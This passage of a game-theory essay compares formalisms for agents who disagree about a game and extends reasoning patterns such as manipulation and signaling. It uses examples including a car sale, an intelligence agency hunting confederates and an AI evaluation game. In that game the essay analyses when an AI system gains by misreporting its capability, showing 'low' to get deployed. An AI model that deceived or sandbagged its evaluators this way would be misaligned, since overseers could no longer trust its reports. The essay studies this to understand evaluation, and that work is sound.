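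A modeler can deal with this by adding a chance node for what the human sees and including it in every block. The human then has the same observation in every block, and the blocks differ only in how that observation depends on the real capability. This dependence is an edge into a chance node, so each agent judges it in its own model.

The same change works in the relay game. Let S be what Carol reads, with edges F → S and S → V. In every block, Carol visits if she reads the code. Bob is certain in Read that she will read whatever he forwards, and in Unread that she won't. In Ann's model, Carol reads it with probability 0.3. Ann is now uncertain about a chance event instead of Carol's block, but the message still takes effect with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

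*Networks of Influence Diagrams* avoids mismatched observations in another way, which would break the relay. It combines the blocks into one large MAID, in which every block has its own copies of the nodes, and it passes Bob's action, rather than his rule, to Ann's block. In Read, Bob is sure that Ann is using Read too, so he responds to the copy of her decision in that block. Nothing she changes in Mixed affects his action, so the calculated effect of her message is 0. The problem doesn't show up in the baseball examples, because the actions passed between blocks there don't depend on what the agent observes. For reasoning patterns, Ann has to apply Bob's rule to the message she is actually considering.

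Foxabbott and colleagues tie each decision rule to what the agent observes and which options it has. If an agent has the same observations and options in two games, it must behave the same way in both. Each agent must also have a rule for every situation in any of the games, including those it thinks impossible, but that rule need not be sensible.

In the evaluation example, the human is certain of the real game, so they lose nothing by having a random rule for the game that the system imagines. Foxabbott and colleagues show that a Nash equilibrium can include such a rule, even though the system, which thinks the human shares its view, has no reason to expect random behavior. The Bayes-Nash equilibrium for blocks requires the rules in every block to be best responses there, so it excludes the random rule if another choice would be better for a human using the system's block.

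Foxabbott and colleagues add a condition called open-mindedness for one of their solution methods. If an agent could face a situation in a given model, the agent must give positive probability to at least one model in which that situation can arise. Otherwise, the agent would have no beliefs from which to calculate the value of its options.

In the relay game, Ann assumes that Carol ignores the message if she is using Unread, which is reasonable if Carol never looks at her phone. But suppose Carol does look at it, and the edge is missing from her block only because she wrongly thinks the phone can't receive messages. If Bob forwards the code, she will see it, and her block has no rule for that. She would probably realize her mistake and visit. The message would then take effect whenever Bob forwarded it, with probability 0.8 instead of 0.24. If the modeler gives Carol even a small initial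 doubt about whether the phone is broken, her visit follows from her own beliefs and payoffs.

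## The four patterns when agents disagree about the game

An edge into Bob's decision must be in a block that Ann thinks he may be using, while edges into chance events and payoffs must be in her own model. Applying this rule to every edge on a path extends each reasoning pattern to agents who disagree. Antos defined such patterns in a 2012 dissertation, but the conditions below are a reconstruction from the path conditions for a single diagram.

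Ann uses her own model to work out what Bob will observe, and Bob uses his block to work out what that observation means for him. So a path from Ann's decision to Bob's payoff follows her model up to what he observes, and his block after that.

In the table, D is Ann's decision, N is Bob's later decision, and A and B are their payoffs. O is what Bob observes of Ann's decision, either D itself or something D affects.

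| Pattern | In Ann's own model | In a block she thinks Bob may be using | In a block she thinks he may attribute to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | D leads to A with no decision in between | – | – |
| Manipulation | D affects O<br>N leads to A | Bob sees O before choosing<br>O leads to B without passing through N | – |
| Revealing-denying | D affects O<br>N leads to A | Bob sees O before choosing<br>O is evidence about some C that leads to B | – |
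| Signaling | D affects O<br>N leads to A | Bob sees O before choosing<br>O shows what Ann chose, and her choice is evidence about some C that leads to B | Ann's choice responds to C<br>C leads to A without passing through D |

All the conditions on Bob must hold in the same block, and his choice must matter to him there. If N leads to A through one of Carol's decisions, the edge into that decision comes from Carol's block, as in the relay game.

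Direct effect needs only Ann's own model because nobody else's choice comes between her decision and her payoff. In the gift game, giving Bob the tool lowers her payoff by 1. Bob may think she is glad to be rid of it, but that doesn't affect her reason to keep it. But her own mistakes do matter. If the tool is worthless to her and she wrongly thinks she would miss it, the decision has direct effect in her block, and that block explains why she keeps it.

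### Manipulation with a broken tool

Suppose Ann knows that the tool is broken. In her model, helping lowers Bob's payoff by 2 whether or not he has the tool, so the edge from the gift to his payoff, G → B, is missing. She assigns probability q to Bob using a block in which the tool works and helping with it raises his payoff by 1, and probability 1 − q to him knowing that it's broken. As before, giving him the tool lowers her payoff by 1 and his help raises it by 5.

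Bob refuses to help without the tool in either block, so keeping it brings Ann 0. If she gives it to him, he helps only if he thinks it works. Giving is therefore worth

q × 4 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 5q − 1.

Manipulation is present for any q above 0, because Ann then thinks the gift might change what helping is worth to Bob. But she gains from giving only if q is above 0.2. At q = 0.1, the prospect of his help is still a reason to give, worth 0.5 to her, but she loses 1 by giving. She therefore expects a net −0.5 from giving and keeps the tool.

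An analyst who looked for G → B in Ann's own model would find only direct effect, which gives Ann a reason to keep the tool but can't explain why she gives it away at q = 0.5, when she expects a payoff of 1.5. If giving it away didn't directly reduce her payoff, the analyst would find no pattern, and the simplification algorithm would replace her decision with a coin toss, lowering her expected payoff from 2.5 to 1.25.

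The edge can also exist in Ann's model without being useful to her. Suppose the tool works and she knows it, but she is sure that Bob thinks it's broken. She expects him to refuse to help even with the tool, so manipulation is missing. She thinks they both lose out, since his help would leave her with 4 and him with 1. To get his help, she would have to convince him that the tool works, perhaps by offering a trial, but that would be a different decision with the revealing-denying pattern.

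Bob doesn't have to know that Ann left the gift. Suppose she leaves a working tool on his doorstep and he thinks it came from his landlord. He sees the tool, it makes helping worth 1 to him, and he helps. His block contains the link from the tool to his payoff, but nothing in it connects Ann's decision with the tool. That link is in her model. A definition that required the whole path to be in Bob's block would therefore miss her reason for leaving the tool.

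Now suppose Ann is certain that Bob believes in the tool, but he doesn't. She gives it to him expecting a utility of 4 and gets −1. Her decision has manipulation in her block, although giving the real Bob this tool could not have persuaded him. The pattern explains why she gave it away, but an analyst needs the block Bob is actually using to predict what happens next.

Ann would presumably learn from a few failures of this kind. If people always learned this way, a modeler could often assume that they had come to agree. Antos and Pfeffer argue that repeated exposure doesn't reliably produce a shared prior, especially among agents with different backgrounds.

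### When the buyer is more confident than the seller

In the inspection version of the car game, neither Ann nor Bob knew whether the car was sound, and both put the probability that it was sound at 0.6. Ann allowed the inspection because Bob would buy the car unseen only if he put that probability above 2/3.

Suppose she still puts the probability that the car is sound at 0.6 but thinks Bob puts it at 0.8. If she refuses the inspection, she expects him to buy anyway, which gives her 5. If she allows it, he buys only if the car is sound, so her expected payoff is 0.6 × 5 = 3. She therefore refuses. The paths are the same as in the case where she allowed the inspection, and only a number in the block she attributes to Bob has changed.

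Ann uses Bob's estimate to predict whether he would buy the car unseen, and her own to predict what an inspection is likely to find. Let s be her probability that the car is sound, and r her probability that Bob would buy it unseen. Allowing the inspection is worth 5s to her and refusing is worth 5r, so she should allow it only if s is greater than r.

Mixing up the estimates can lead her to the wrong choice. Suppose she gives probability 0.7 to Bob's estimate being 0.8 and 0.3 to it being 0.6. Refusing the inspection is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 to her, and allowing it is still worth 3. If she also used 0.8 to predict the inspection's result, she would value allowing it at 4 and would allow it.

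She can also be wrong about Bob's belief. If she is certain it is 0.8 but it is actually 0.6, she refuses the inspection and he walks away. She gets 0 instead of the 5 she expected. By her own estimate, an inspection would have been worth 3.

Ann's refusal gives Bob no evidence about the car, because in his block she knows nothing about it that he doesn't. Even if he learns that she puts the probability at only 0.6, he can treat this as a mistake and keep to 0.8. If he thought her estimate came from something she had seen, his block would include an information edge to her decision, and she would have to consider what a refusal might signal.

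Ann and Bob may also disagree about the inspection. Suppose both think the car is sound with probability 0.6, but Ann knows that the inspector calls every car sound, while Bob thinks the inspector is reliable. Ann allows the inspection and expects a payoff of 5, because Bob will buy the car whether or not it is sound. In her model, the report does not depend on the car's condition. The revealing-denying pattern is still present, because in Bob's block the report is evidence of the car's condition.

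If the inspector is reliable but Bob is convinced that every report is made up, he will ignore the result. He won't buy the car whether or not it is inspected, and if Ann knows this, she has no reason to prefer either option.

### What Bob thinks Ann knows

Bob can act on a tool or an inspector's report without asking why Ann provided it, but a signal persuades him because she chose it. In the original car game, he buys after a demonstration because he thinks Ann knows the car's condition and would have to pay more to demonstrate a bad car. Ann has a reason to signal if she thinks he holds both beliefs, whether or not either is true.

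Suppose a demonstration really costs 1 for any car, but Ann is certain that Bob thinks it costs 1 for a sound car and 6 for a bad one. When both knew that the costs were equal, Bob learned nothing from a demonstration under the restriction to well-distinguishing strategies. Now he takes it as proof that the car is sound, and buys. Whether the car is sound or bad, Ann gets 5 − 1 = 4 by demonstrating it and 0 by not doing so, so she always demonstrates it. Bob expects to gain 2 from the purchase but loses 0.4 on average.

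Ann may not know the car's condition herself. Suppose the unequal costs are real and she has just inherited the car, but Bob thinks she has been driving it for years. A demonstration costs her 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3 on average and leads to a sale worth 5, so she expects to gain 2. Her choice carries no information about the car's condition, but Bob thinks it does. An analyst who required an information edge from C to D in Ann's own model would miss this incentive.

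The opposite belief can remove the reason to signal. Suppose Ann knows that the car is sound but is certain that Bob thinks she doesn't know. She then expects a demonstration to leave his estimate at 0.6 and only lower her payoff by 1, so she doesn't stage one. If Bob in fact realizes that she knows, and would take a demonstration as proof, she gives up a payoff of 4.

To check these cases in the belief graph, an analyst follows an edge A.B from Ann's block to a block she thinks Bob may be using, then an edge B.A to a block he thinks she may be using. The other patterns need this second step only if their paths run through further decisions or if Bob has to predict something Ann will do.

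Antos illustrates the theory by asking whether one player would want to lie to another, and the answer depends on the same step. In the card game, Ann does best if Bob guesses "high", whatever the card is. If Bob knows this, he has no reason to believe what she tells him about the card.

Now suppose Ann thinks Bob mistakenly believes that she wins $10 when he guesses correctly. In the game he has in mind, they both want him to guess correctly, and in one equilibrium she tells the truth and he believes her. If she expects him to play that equilibrium, she says "high" every time and gets $10. Bob also expects to win every time, but he wins only when the card is high.

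A similar motive appears in the two-round employment game, where a bad agent may pretend to be good in the first round so that the principal trusts it and offers a high price in the second. Antos and Pfeffer list this as manipulation, in addition to the signaling pattern for the same decision. A single round of hard work is enough to win full trust if the principal is sure that bad agents never pretend, but it is weaker evidence of a good type if the principal knows that they sometimes do. An agent deciding whether to pretend therefore needs to know what the principal thinks bad agents do.

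### Completeness without a common prior

Antos and Pfeffer state that in every Bayesian game, with or without a common prior, any decision an agent has reason to deliberate about has at least one of the four patterns. *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* earlier showed this for agents who share a diagram.

The argument for the conditions reconstructed here starts from the fact that Ann's expected utility is an average over the blocks the others may be using. If two of her options have different averages, their expected utilities must differ for at least one combination of blocks that she thinks possible. With that combination fixed, the argument for a shared diagram applies, so her decision has direct effect unless her influence has to pass through another decision.

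Suppose Bob makes the first decision that responds to hers. If his strategy is well-distinguishing, he responds only to observations that are relevant to his payoff in his own block. They can be relevant in the same three ways as before, which correspond to the patterns of manipulation, signaling and revealing-denying.

In signaling, Ann's choice is evidence about C only if Bob thinks it varies with C. He must then also think that C matters to her payoff, because otherwise a well-distinguishing strategy wouldn't vary with C. The conditions in the last column of the table come from these requirements. Any further decision on these paths must matter to the agent who makes it, in the block that agent is using.

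The restriction to well-distinguishing strategies is necessary. A single diagram that everybody knows is a Bayesian game with one block, so the card game with shared beliefs is a counterexample if Bob may copy an uninformative message.

When agents disagree, the restriction has to apply to each agent within its own block. For example, in Ann's model the broken tool makes no difference to what Bob's options are worth, so if the restriction were applied there, he should ignore the tool. In Bob's own block it makes a difference of 3, so he is right to respond to it, given his beliefs.

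This limits how much the patterns can help a modeler who knows little about the agents. Antos says the analysis can help predict behavior without restrictive assumptions about the agents' rationality or how they make decisions. It doesn't assume that they have all found the same equilibrium, but a modeler who concludes that a decision doesn't matter is still assuming that nobody reacts to things irrelevant to their own payoffs. People who copy others out of habit, or resent a slight that the model leaves out, may give an agent reasons that the analysis misses.

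Completeness covers only the reasons that exist in the game and the agents' beliefs as written down, so the result also depends on which blocks the modeler includes. Suppose Ann assigns probability 0.3 to Bob believing that the broken tool works, but the modeler has left out the block in which he believes this. The analysis then finds only her reason to keep the tool, although giving it away is worth 0.5 to her.

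As with a shared diagram, a pattern doesn't guarantee that the decision matters to the agent or show which option is better. It also doesn't show that the agent is right about the other agents.

### Looking for confederates

Antos and Pfeffer illustrate the extended theory with an intelligence agency where either none of the members or exactly two are confederates of the enemy. The members gather information, then summarize and interpret it for their superiors, who combine the results and make decisions. Confederates try to subvert this work. A loyal member wants to know which pairs to fear most, and which pairs are most likely to be the confederates if a particular piece of information turns out to be false.

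Antos and Pfeffer look for members whose decisions fit the manipulation, signaling or revealing-denying pattern. The paths show which variable each of these members might falsify and whom that would affect. This doesn't require exact payoffs or all the probabilities. A conventional analysis would instead compute all the Bayes-Nash equilibria and compare the behavior they predict with what the members have done.

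A small agency is enough to test the method. Kim visits a site and reports whether it is safe for an operation. Max reads the report and writes a summary, and Ruth, the director, reads the summary and decides whether to go ahead. Nia files the papers afterwards. Ruth is loyal. She gives each pair of her three colleagues a probability of 0.1 of being the confederates, which leaves 0.7 for there being none. (A chance node in her model picks the pair, or none.)

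Kim and Max can both influence Ruth's decision through what they write, and a confederate would care about that decision. Nia can't influence it, because she acts after everyone else. If the summary turns out to be false, an investigator can therefore tell from the graph, without solving the game, to examine Kim's report and Max's summary rather than Nia's filing.

A loyal Max has the same pattern as a disloyal one. He also has a reason to care what he writes, because he wants Ruth to go ahead if the site is safe. The arrows may be identical in both cases even though the payoffs are opposite. The pattern shows that Max's position gives him influence. To conclude that he would gain by lying, an analyst has to add that he is a confederate who wants the operation to fail.

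Antos and Pfeffer go further and say that members with these patterns are "more susceptible to being confederates than other agents". It is reasonable to fear Kim and Max more than Nia, because they could do more damage, but it doesn't follow that they are more likely to be confederates. Before anything has gone wrong, Ruth gives each of the three a probability of 0.2, and learning what their jobs allow them to do is no reason to change it.

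The claim would hold if the enemy chose whom to recruit and preferred people with influence. A member's position would then be evidence about their loyalty. But a modeler would have to include this assumption about how the enemy recruits in Ruth's beliefs.

A false summary gives Ruth evidence, but how much depends on numbers that aren't in the graph. Suppose the summary is false with probability 0.8 if Kim and Max are both confederates and with probability 0.5 if only one is. If there are no confederates, it can still be false through an honest mistake. The table shows Ruth's probabilities before and after she discovers it is false, for two rates of honest mistakes.

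| Confederates | Before | After, if honest mistakes occur 5% of the time | After, if they occur 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Kim and Max | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Kim and Nia | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Max and Nia | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Kim and Max become the most suspicious pair at both rates, as the patterns suggest. But if honest mistakes are common, it remains more likely than not that nobody is a confederate. When there is a good innocent explanation, a motive to falsify the summary is only weak evidence that anyone did.

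The rarer honest mistakes are, the more likely it is that Nia is a confederate. If the rate of honest mistakes is 5%, that probability rises from 0.2 to almost a half, although she couldn't have affected the summary. Confederates come in pairs, so evidence against Kim or Max is also evidence against a possible partner. An investigator who considered only people with a relevant pattern would overlook her.

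Even a confederate in the right position may have nothing to gain by lying. Suppose Kim is above suspicion and always reports accurately, and the site is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Max passes on the truth if he is loyal and reverses it if he is disloyal. If Ruth thinks Max is disloyal with probability c, she believes a "safe" summary is true with probability 1 − c. She goes ahead only if she thinks the site is safe with probability above 0.75, so the summary can persuade her only if c is below 0.25.

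A disloyal Max who thinks c is 0.1 therefore has a reason to call an unsafe site safe. If he thinks c is 0.4, he expects Ruth to call off the operation whatever he writes, so he gains nothing by lying. The arrows are the same in both cases. Antos and Pfeffer suggest that a modeler who knows the payoffs and probabilities should use the patterns to decide which variables are worth checking, then calculate what a suspected confederate would gain by misreporting each one. For Max, the modeler has to use the suspicion Max thinks Ruth has, which may differ from her actual suspicion.

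## Two other ways to model disagreement about the game

Blocks are one of several ways to represent what Max thinks Ruth suspects. Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal presented a related formalism in *Networks of Influence Diagrams* two years before Antos and Pfeffer introduced blocks. In 2025, Foxabbott and colleagues proposed another, the incomplete-information MAID. Neither paper defines reasoning patterns, but both formalisms can express some beliefs that are awkward to represent with blocks.

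### Networks of influence diagrams

A network of influence diagrams is a graph in which every node is a MAID representing a mental model that an agent might use. Gal and Pfeffer already called these nodes blocks. The graph may contain cycles, so Ann can reason about Bob reasoning about her, and so on without end.

A network represents an agent's beliefs about the others as chance nodes inside the model, whereas Antos and Pfeffer's version keeps those beliefs separate from the model. For example, the value of the node Mod[Ann, D] is the block that Ann thinks D's owner is using to make decision D. Like any chance node, this node can depend on other events, so Ann's beliefs about Bob can depend on her beliefs about Carol.

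A voting example shows why that matters. Alice, Bob and Carol are choosing one of themselves to chair a committee. Alice is the current chair and stays on if the vote is a three-way tie. Staying on is worth 2 to her, and if she loses but voted for the winner, she gets 1. She assigns probability 0.5 to Bob and Carol having agreed to back Carol, 0.3 to their having agreed to back Bob, and 0.2 to their having no agreement. If they have an agreement, the one who promised to vote for the other breaks the promise with probability 0.1.

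Suppose Bob and Carol vote for themselves if they have no agreement. The first column of probabilities below accounts for the possible agreement. The second keeps the same overall chances for Bob's vote and for Carol's, but treats the two votes as independent.

| How Bob and Carol vote | Linked by an agreement | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both for Carol | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Both for Bob | 0.27 | 0.15 |
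| For different people | 0.28 | 0.52 |

With the agreement, voting for herself is worth 2 × 0.28 = 0.56 to Alice, and voting for Carol is worth 0.45 + 0.28 = 0.73, so she votes for Carol. If the votes were independent, the values would be about 1.05 and 0.85, and she would vote for herself. Blocks treat beliefs about different agents as independent, so in them Alice votes for herself unless the modeler adds the agreement to her model as a chance node.

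### When agents don't do what is best

A network also has Mod nodes for an agent's own decisions. Such a node usually points with certainty to its own block. If it gives some probability to another block, the agent expects to make that decision using a model it doesn't currently accept. An equilibrium therefore contains both best-response strategies, which are what agents should do given their beliefs, and actually played strategies, which are what they will do.

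In one example, a toothpaste company decides whether to advertise, then whether to increase production. Advertising raises the probability of high sales from 0.5 to 0.7, but the executives know that after advertising they will believe the probability is 0.9.

| Decisions | High sales | Low sales | True expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertise and increase production | 70 | −120 | 13 |
| Advertise only | 50 | −40 | 23 |
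| Increase production only | 80 | −60 | 10 |
| Neither | 60 | −30 | 15 |

After advertising, the overconfident executives would value an increase in production at 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 120 = 51 and no increase at 41. So they would increase production, although their best response is not to. They foresee this, so they don't advertise, which they expect to yield 15 rather than the 13 from advertising. If they could trust their later judgment, they would advertise and expect 23.

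(The published table has −70 where this one has −120. With −70, advertising and increasing production is worth 28, more than any alternative, so the overconfidence would do no harm and the published conclusion would not follow.)

Gal and Pfeffer also built a network to play rock-paper-scissors. In it, the opponent may follow a predictable pattern, expect the program to exploit that pattern, or think one step further ahead. If the next move in the pattern is rock, these opponents play rock, scissors and paper respectively. One more step would lead back to rock, so three models are enough.

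The program learned during play how likely each model was, and it beat all ten of the leading entrants from an earlier programming competition in matches of 3,000 rounds. But Gal and Pfeffer had limited the opponents' history to the last 100 rounds and switched off the feature that returned the former champion to equilibrium play when it was losing. The result shows that a program can learn which mental model an opponent is using, but the matches didn't test disagreement about the game, because every entrant knew the rules and payoffs.

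### Turning a network into one MAID

To solve a network, a program first converts it into a single MAID:

1. It copies every block. Events that come after a decision get a separate copy for each agent, because agents may expect different decisions.
2. For each decision in each block, it adds a decision node for the owner's best response.
3. It adds a chance node for what each agent expects to happen at that decision. This node works like a switch: depending on the value of the Mod node, it copies the action from the same block or from another one.
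4. It connects the blocks through these switches.

In the market example, Ann and Bob disagree about rain. Each block has its own weather node, with its own probability of rain. The switch for Bob's decision in the Wet block copies his action from the Dry block, so Ann expects him to sell ice cream.

With n agents and b blocks of s nodes each, the combined MAID has at most roughly n × b × s nodes. Its graph is acyclic even if the network has cycles, as long as no agent's expectations about its own decision are circular.

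An analyst who looked for reasoning patterns in the combined MAID would miss some, as in the relay game, because the switches copy actions instead of rules.

### Do these networks assume a common prior?

Networks of influence diagrams do not require a common prior over types, though Foxabbott and colleagues mistakenly describe them as assuming one. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* explicitly drops the assumption in its section on conflicting beliefs, and its conclusion lists agents without a common prior among the situations the formalism can express.

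One of the baseball examples has no common prior. Bob is certain that the runner is slow and that Alice is using a block in which the runner is fast. In that block, Alice is certain that Bob is using his block. A common prior would have to give this pair of blocks a positive probability. Given that pair, the runner would have to be both slow, as Bob is certain, and fast, as Alice is certain.

The conversion produces a combined MAID with a single probability distribution, which may be the source of the confusion. This distribution doesn't give Alice and Bob a shared prior about the actual runner, because it covers two separate nodes for the runner's speed, one for each block.

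Gal and Pfeffer also prove that every Bayesian game has an equivalent network whose size is at most proportional to the game's size. In their definition of a Bayesian game, each type has its own distribution over the other agents' types, and these distributions need not come from a common prior.

### Incomplete-information MAIDs

An incomplete-information MAID consists of a set of agents and a set of subjective MAIDs, one of which is the objective model. Each subjective MAID S contains an ordinary MAID and, for every agent i, a distribution Pᵢˢ over all the subjective MAIDs. It therefore describes a game and the agents' beliefs about it.

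These distributions must satisfy a coherence condition:

Pᵢˢ({S′ : Pᵢˢ′ = Pᵢˢ}) = 1.

Agents know their own beliefs. An agent may be unsure which game it is in, but it gives positive probability only to subjective MAIDs in which it has the beliefs it actually has.

In the evaluation game, the human can see the AI system's capability and cares about honesty, but the system thinks that the human can't see it and wants to avoid high capability. Two subjective MAIDs describe the situation:

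| Subjective MAID | Game | The human is certain of | The system is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (objective) | The real one | Honesty | Capability |
| Capability | The one the system imagines | Capability | Capability |

A common prior p would have to satisfy

p(S′) = Σ over S of Pᵢˢ(S′) · p(S)

for every agent i and every S′. The system gives Honesty a probability of 0 in both rows, so p(Honesty) would have to be 0. But no such prior could lead the human to be certain of Honesty.

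Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their formalism is equivalent to one that uses game trees. They translate each MAID into a tree, or each tree into a MAID, and keep the beliefs the same. This preserves every policy's expected utility under each agent's beliefs. The equivalence applies once the agents have their beliefs. Without a common prior, there is no earlier stage at which chance could have drawn those beliefs from a known distribution.

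A Nash equilibrium exists if there are finitely many models and options and every agent has perfect recall. The proof carries over from the trees.

### Why Nash equilibrium predicts so little

Foxabbott and colleagues then argue that Nash equilibrium is unsuitable for these games. It requires each agent to respond as well as possible given its own beliefs, but doesn't require the agent to expect others to do the same. As a result, an equilibrium may assign a random rule to the human the system imagines.

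This leaves the equilibrium with almost no predictive power. If the imagined human deploys at random, the system expects a payoff of 0 whatever it shows, so every policy is a best response. The real human deploys the system only if it shows its true capability. There are therefore Nash equilibria in which the system is always honest, always shows "low" or always shows the opposite of the truth. Its real expected payoffs in these equilibria are 1, 0.8 and −1, respectively.

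The Bayes-Nash equilibrium used with blocks avoids this problem, but it still allows more than one outcome. In the game the system imagines, there is also an equilibrium in which the system always shows "high" and the human deploys only systems that do. The real human would then deploy the system only if its capability was high, so the system's expected payoff would be 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

### Recursive best response

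Foxabbott and colleagues propose an alternative for finite hierarchies of belief. In a subjective MAID of depth 0, the modeler has fixed the policies of all agents but one, which leaves an ordinary decision problem. At depth k, the agents' beliefs are about MAIDs of depth k − 1 or less.

The procedure starts with agents whose beliefs are about depth-0 MAIDs. It works backward from their last decisions to find their best responses, then replaces their beliefs with these fixed policies, which reduces the depth by one. After k rounds, every agent in the objective model has a policy.

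For the evaluation game, Foxabbott and colleagues use a hierarchy of depth 3:

1. The imagined human expects the system to show its true capability, and so deploys it only if it shows "low".
2. The system expects this response, and so always shows "low".
3. The real human expects the system to show "low" but can see its capability, and so deploys it only if "low" is true.

This gives a single, plausible prediction, but it depends on where the hierarchy starts. If the imagined human expected the system to show the opposite of its capability, the same procedure would make the system always show "high". If the imagined human expected a random display, they would learn nothing from it and always deploy, because they would expect 0.4 from deploying. The system would then have no reason to prefer either display.

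Adding layers doesn't remove the dependence. With two more layers, an imagined human would expect the system to always show "low", and the procedure wouldn't determine how they should respond to an unexpected "high".

Foxabbott and colleagues say that their solution guarantees common knowledge of rationality. In this example, the guarantee doesn't hold at the bottom of the hierarchy, because the honest system in step 1 isn't choosing its best option. A highly capable system would do better by showing "low". They suggest that the imagined human may not think of the system as maximizing its utility.

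### The patterns in the evaluation game

The path conditions can show what kind of reason the system has for its choice, although Foxabbott and colleagues don't analyze their game this way. Let C be the AI system's capability, R what the system shows, D the human's decision, A the system's payoff, and H the human's payoff.

In the real game, the pattern is manipulation. The human sees the display (R → D), the system's payoff depends on deployment (D → A), and the display affects the human's payoff because the human values honesty (R → H). Showing the truth raises deployment's value to the human from −5 to 1. The display isn't a signal, because the human already sees C.

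In the game the system imagines, the edge R → H is missing, so there is no manipulation. The human can't see C but cares about it, which opens the back-door path R ← C → H. Signaling also requires a path from C to the system's own payoff that doesn't go through R, which is missing here because the system gets 1 if the human deploys it, whatever its capability. If the human knew this, they would have no reason to believe the display, just as Bob has no reason to believe Ann in the card game. They would deploy the system whatever it showed.

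The signaling pattern is present if the system thinks the human trusts its display. With blocks, a modeler can represent that trust by adding a third block, Trusting, in which a false display lowers the system's utility by 3. The system gains only 2 from being deployed instead of rejected, so in that block it is always honest, and the human deploys it only if it shows "low". The real system has no such penalty but is certain that the human is using Trusting. Its choice then meets all the conditions for signaling under disagreement, and its best response is always to show "low".

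| What the system does | Payoff it expects | Real expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always shows "low" | 1 | 0.8 |
| Shows its true capability | 0.8 | 1 |

The system therefore chooses the policy that is worse for it in reality, to send a signal that the real human doesn't need. An analyst with only the real diagram would find manipulation and expect the system to be honest. The human's expected payoff also falls, from 1 to 0.9.

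Leaving out the Trusting block would also mislead the analyst. With only the two original games, the system's decision has no pattern in the game it imagines, so the simplification algorithm would replace that decision with a random display. The real human would then deploy the system half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.

Both patterns are present if the system is unsure about the human. Suppose it gives probability q to the human seeing its capability and caring about honesty, and 1 − q to the human trusting its display. If its capability is high, showing "low" is worth

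(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q,

and showing "high" is worth 2q − 1. It should be honest if q is above 0.5. If its capability is low, showing "low" always gets it deployed. An incomplete-information MAID can represent this doubt directly, as uncertainty between a game with the edge C → D and one without it. With blocks, the modeler has to add a chance node for what the human sees.

### What each formalism can express

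All three formalisms allow agents to disagree about probabilities, payoffs and edges, and none requires a common prior. They differ in what else an agent can believe:

| | Blocks | Networks of influence diagrams | Incomplete-information MAIDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an agent's beliefs are about | The block each other agent is using | The block behind each decision, including its own | The game and everyone's beliefs, taken together |
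| Beliefs about different agents | Independent | Can depend on each other | Can depend on each other |
| Doubt about which game is real | Needs a chance node | Needs a chance node | Direct |
| Agents who don't choose their best option | Only by changing their payoffs | Fixed rules, or decisions made with another block | Fixed policies |
| Different options in different models | Allowed if the rules can be matched | Not allowed | Allowed |
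| Reasoning patterns | Defined | Not defined | Not defined |

The greater flexibility of incomplete-information MAIDs can make them much larger. If an agent thinks that each of four others may have any of four views, every combination of views needs its own subjective MAID, for a total of 4⁴ = 256, although four blocks would be enough to describe the views.

An analyst could still look for patterns in an incomplete-information MAID by checking the path conditions in each subjective MAID that an agent thinks possible. The edges into chance events and payoffs are those in that subjective MAID, and the beliefs that the other agents hold in it determine how they respond.

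Other recent formalisms are less suitable for this purpose. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) describes causal Bayesian games, in which players agree on a list of possible diagrams but have private beliefs about which is correct. In its example, a defender thinks an attacker may know whether the defender can retaliate, but the attacker does not. The players act independently, with no causal path from one player's decision to another's. This rules out manipulation and signaling, since both require one player to respond to another.

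*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) is closer to recursive best response. An agent predicts several strategies the others might use, weights them with a Poisson distribution, and plays a best response to the mixture. The mixture represents uncertainty about how others will behave in a given environment, not disagreement about the environment itself.

Foxabbott and colleagues hoped their formalism would help with getting an AI system to report what it knows. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study this problem with single-agent diagrams. They prove that no training method based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. A system that learns to give the answers its evaluators would judge true can earn the same rewards in training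 as one that reports its own beliefs. In their weather example, the evaluators affect the system only through feedback and make no strategic decisions, so the diagram has no second agent for the system to manipulate or signal to.

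## How the patterns relate to causal effects and to manipulation in the ordinary sense

The path conditions for direct effect and manipulation don't exactly match the established meanings of those terms. In statistics, a direct effect is a kind of causal effect, and in everyday speech, manipulation is usually a kind of wrongdoing.

### Are the edges causal?

A MAID has to represent the probabilities correctly, but it can do that even when an edge between chance nodes points from effect to cause. Suppose Ann checks a barometer before stocking her market stall. It rains half the time, and the needle points to "low" with probability 0.8 if rain is coming and 0.2 if it isn't. A modeler can draw the edge from the rain to the needle or from the needle to the rain, and in both diagrams a low reading puts the chance of rain at 0.8. But if somebody turns the needle to "low" by hand, the chance of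 rain stays at 0.5, and only the diagram with the edge from the rain to the needle gives that result.

Turning the needle is an intervention, an action that sets a variable from outside. In Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, interventions are on the second level, above predictions from observation and below counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if something had been different. Hammond and colleagues place MAIDs between the first two levels, because a decision works like an intervention but a path between other variables need not be causal. If Bob had the option of turning the needle, an edge from the needle to the rain would give him control over the weather, so the modeler would have to reverse the edge.

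A causal game is a MAID that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on any variable, whatever decision rules the agents use. An intervention replaces the probability table of the variable it sets and leaves every other table unchanged.

The reasoning patterns don't need this stronger condition, because they concern what an agent can gain by choosing one option over another, and an ordinary MAID must already represent the consequences of decisions correctly. An analyst needs a causal game for questions about changes that no agent in the game can make, such as a passing child turning Ann's barometer.

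### Interventions before and after the agents settle their rules

The result of an intervention in a game also depends on whether the agents know about it when they choose their decision rules. Hammond and colleagues distinguish post-policy interventions, which leave the agents' rules unchanged, from pre-policy interventions, which the agents can take into account. These terms refer to what the agents know, not to the order of play.

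In the equilibrium of the hiring game where everybody goes to university and the firm hires only graduates, the worker's expected payoff is 3.5. Suppose a lottery instead sends half of all workers to university, whatever their temperament.

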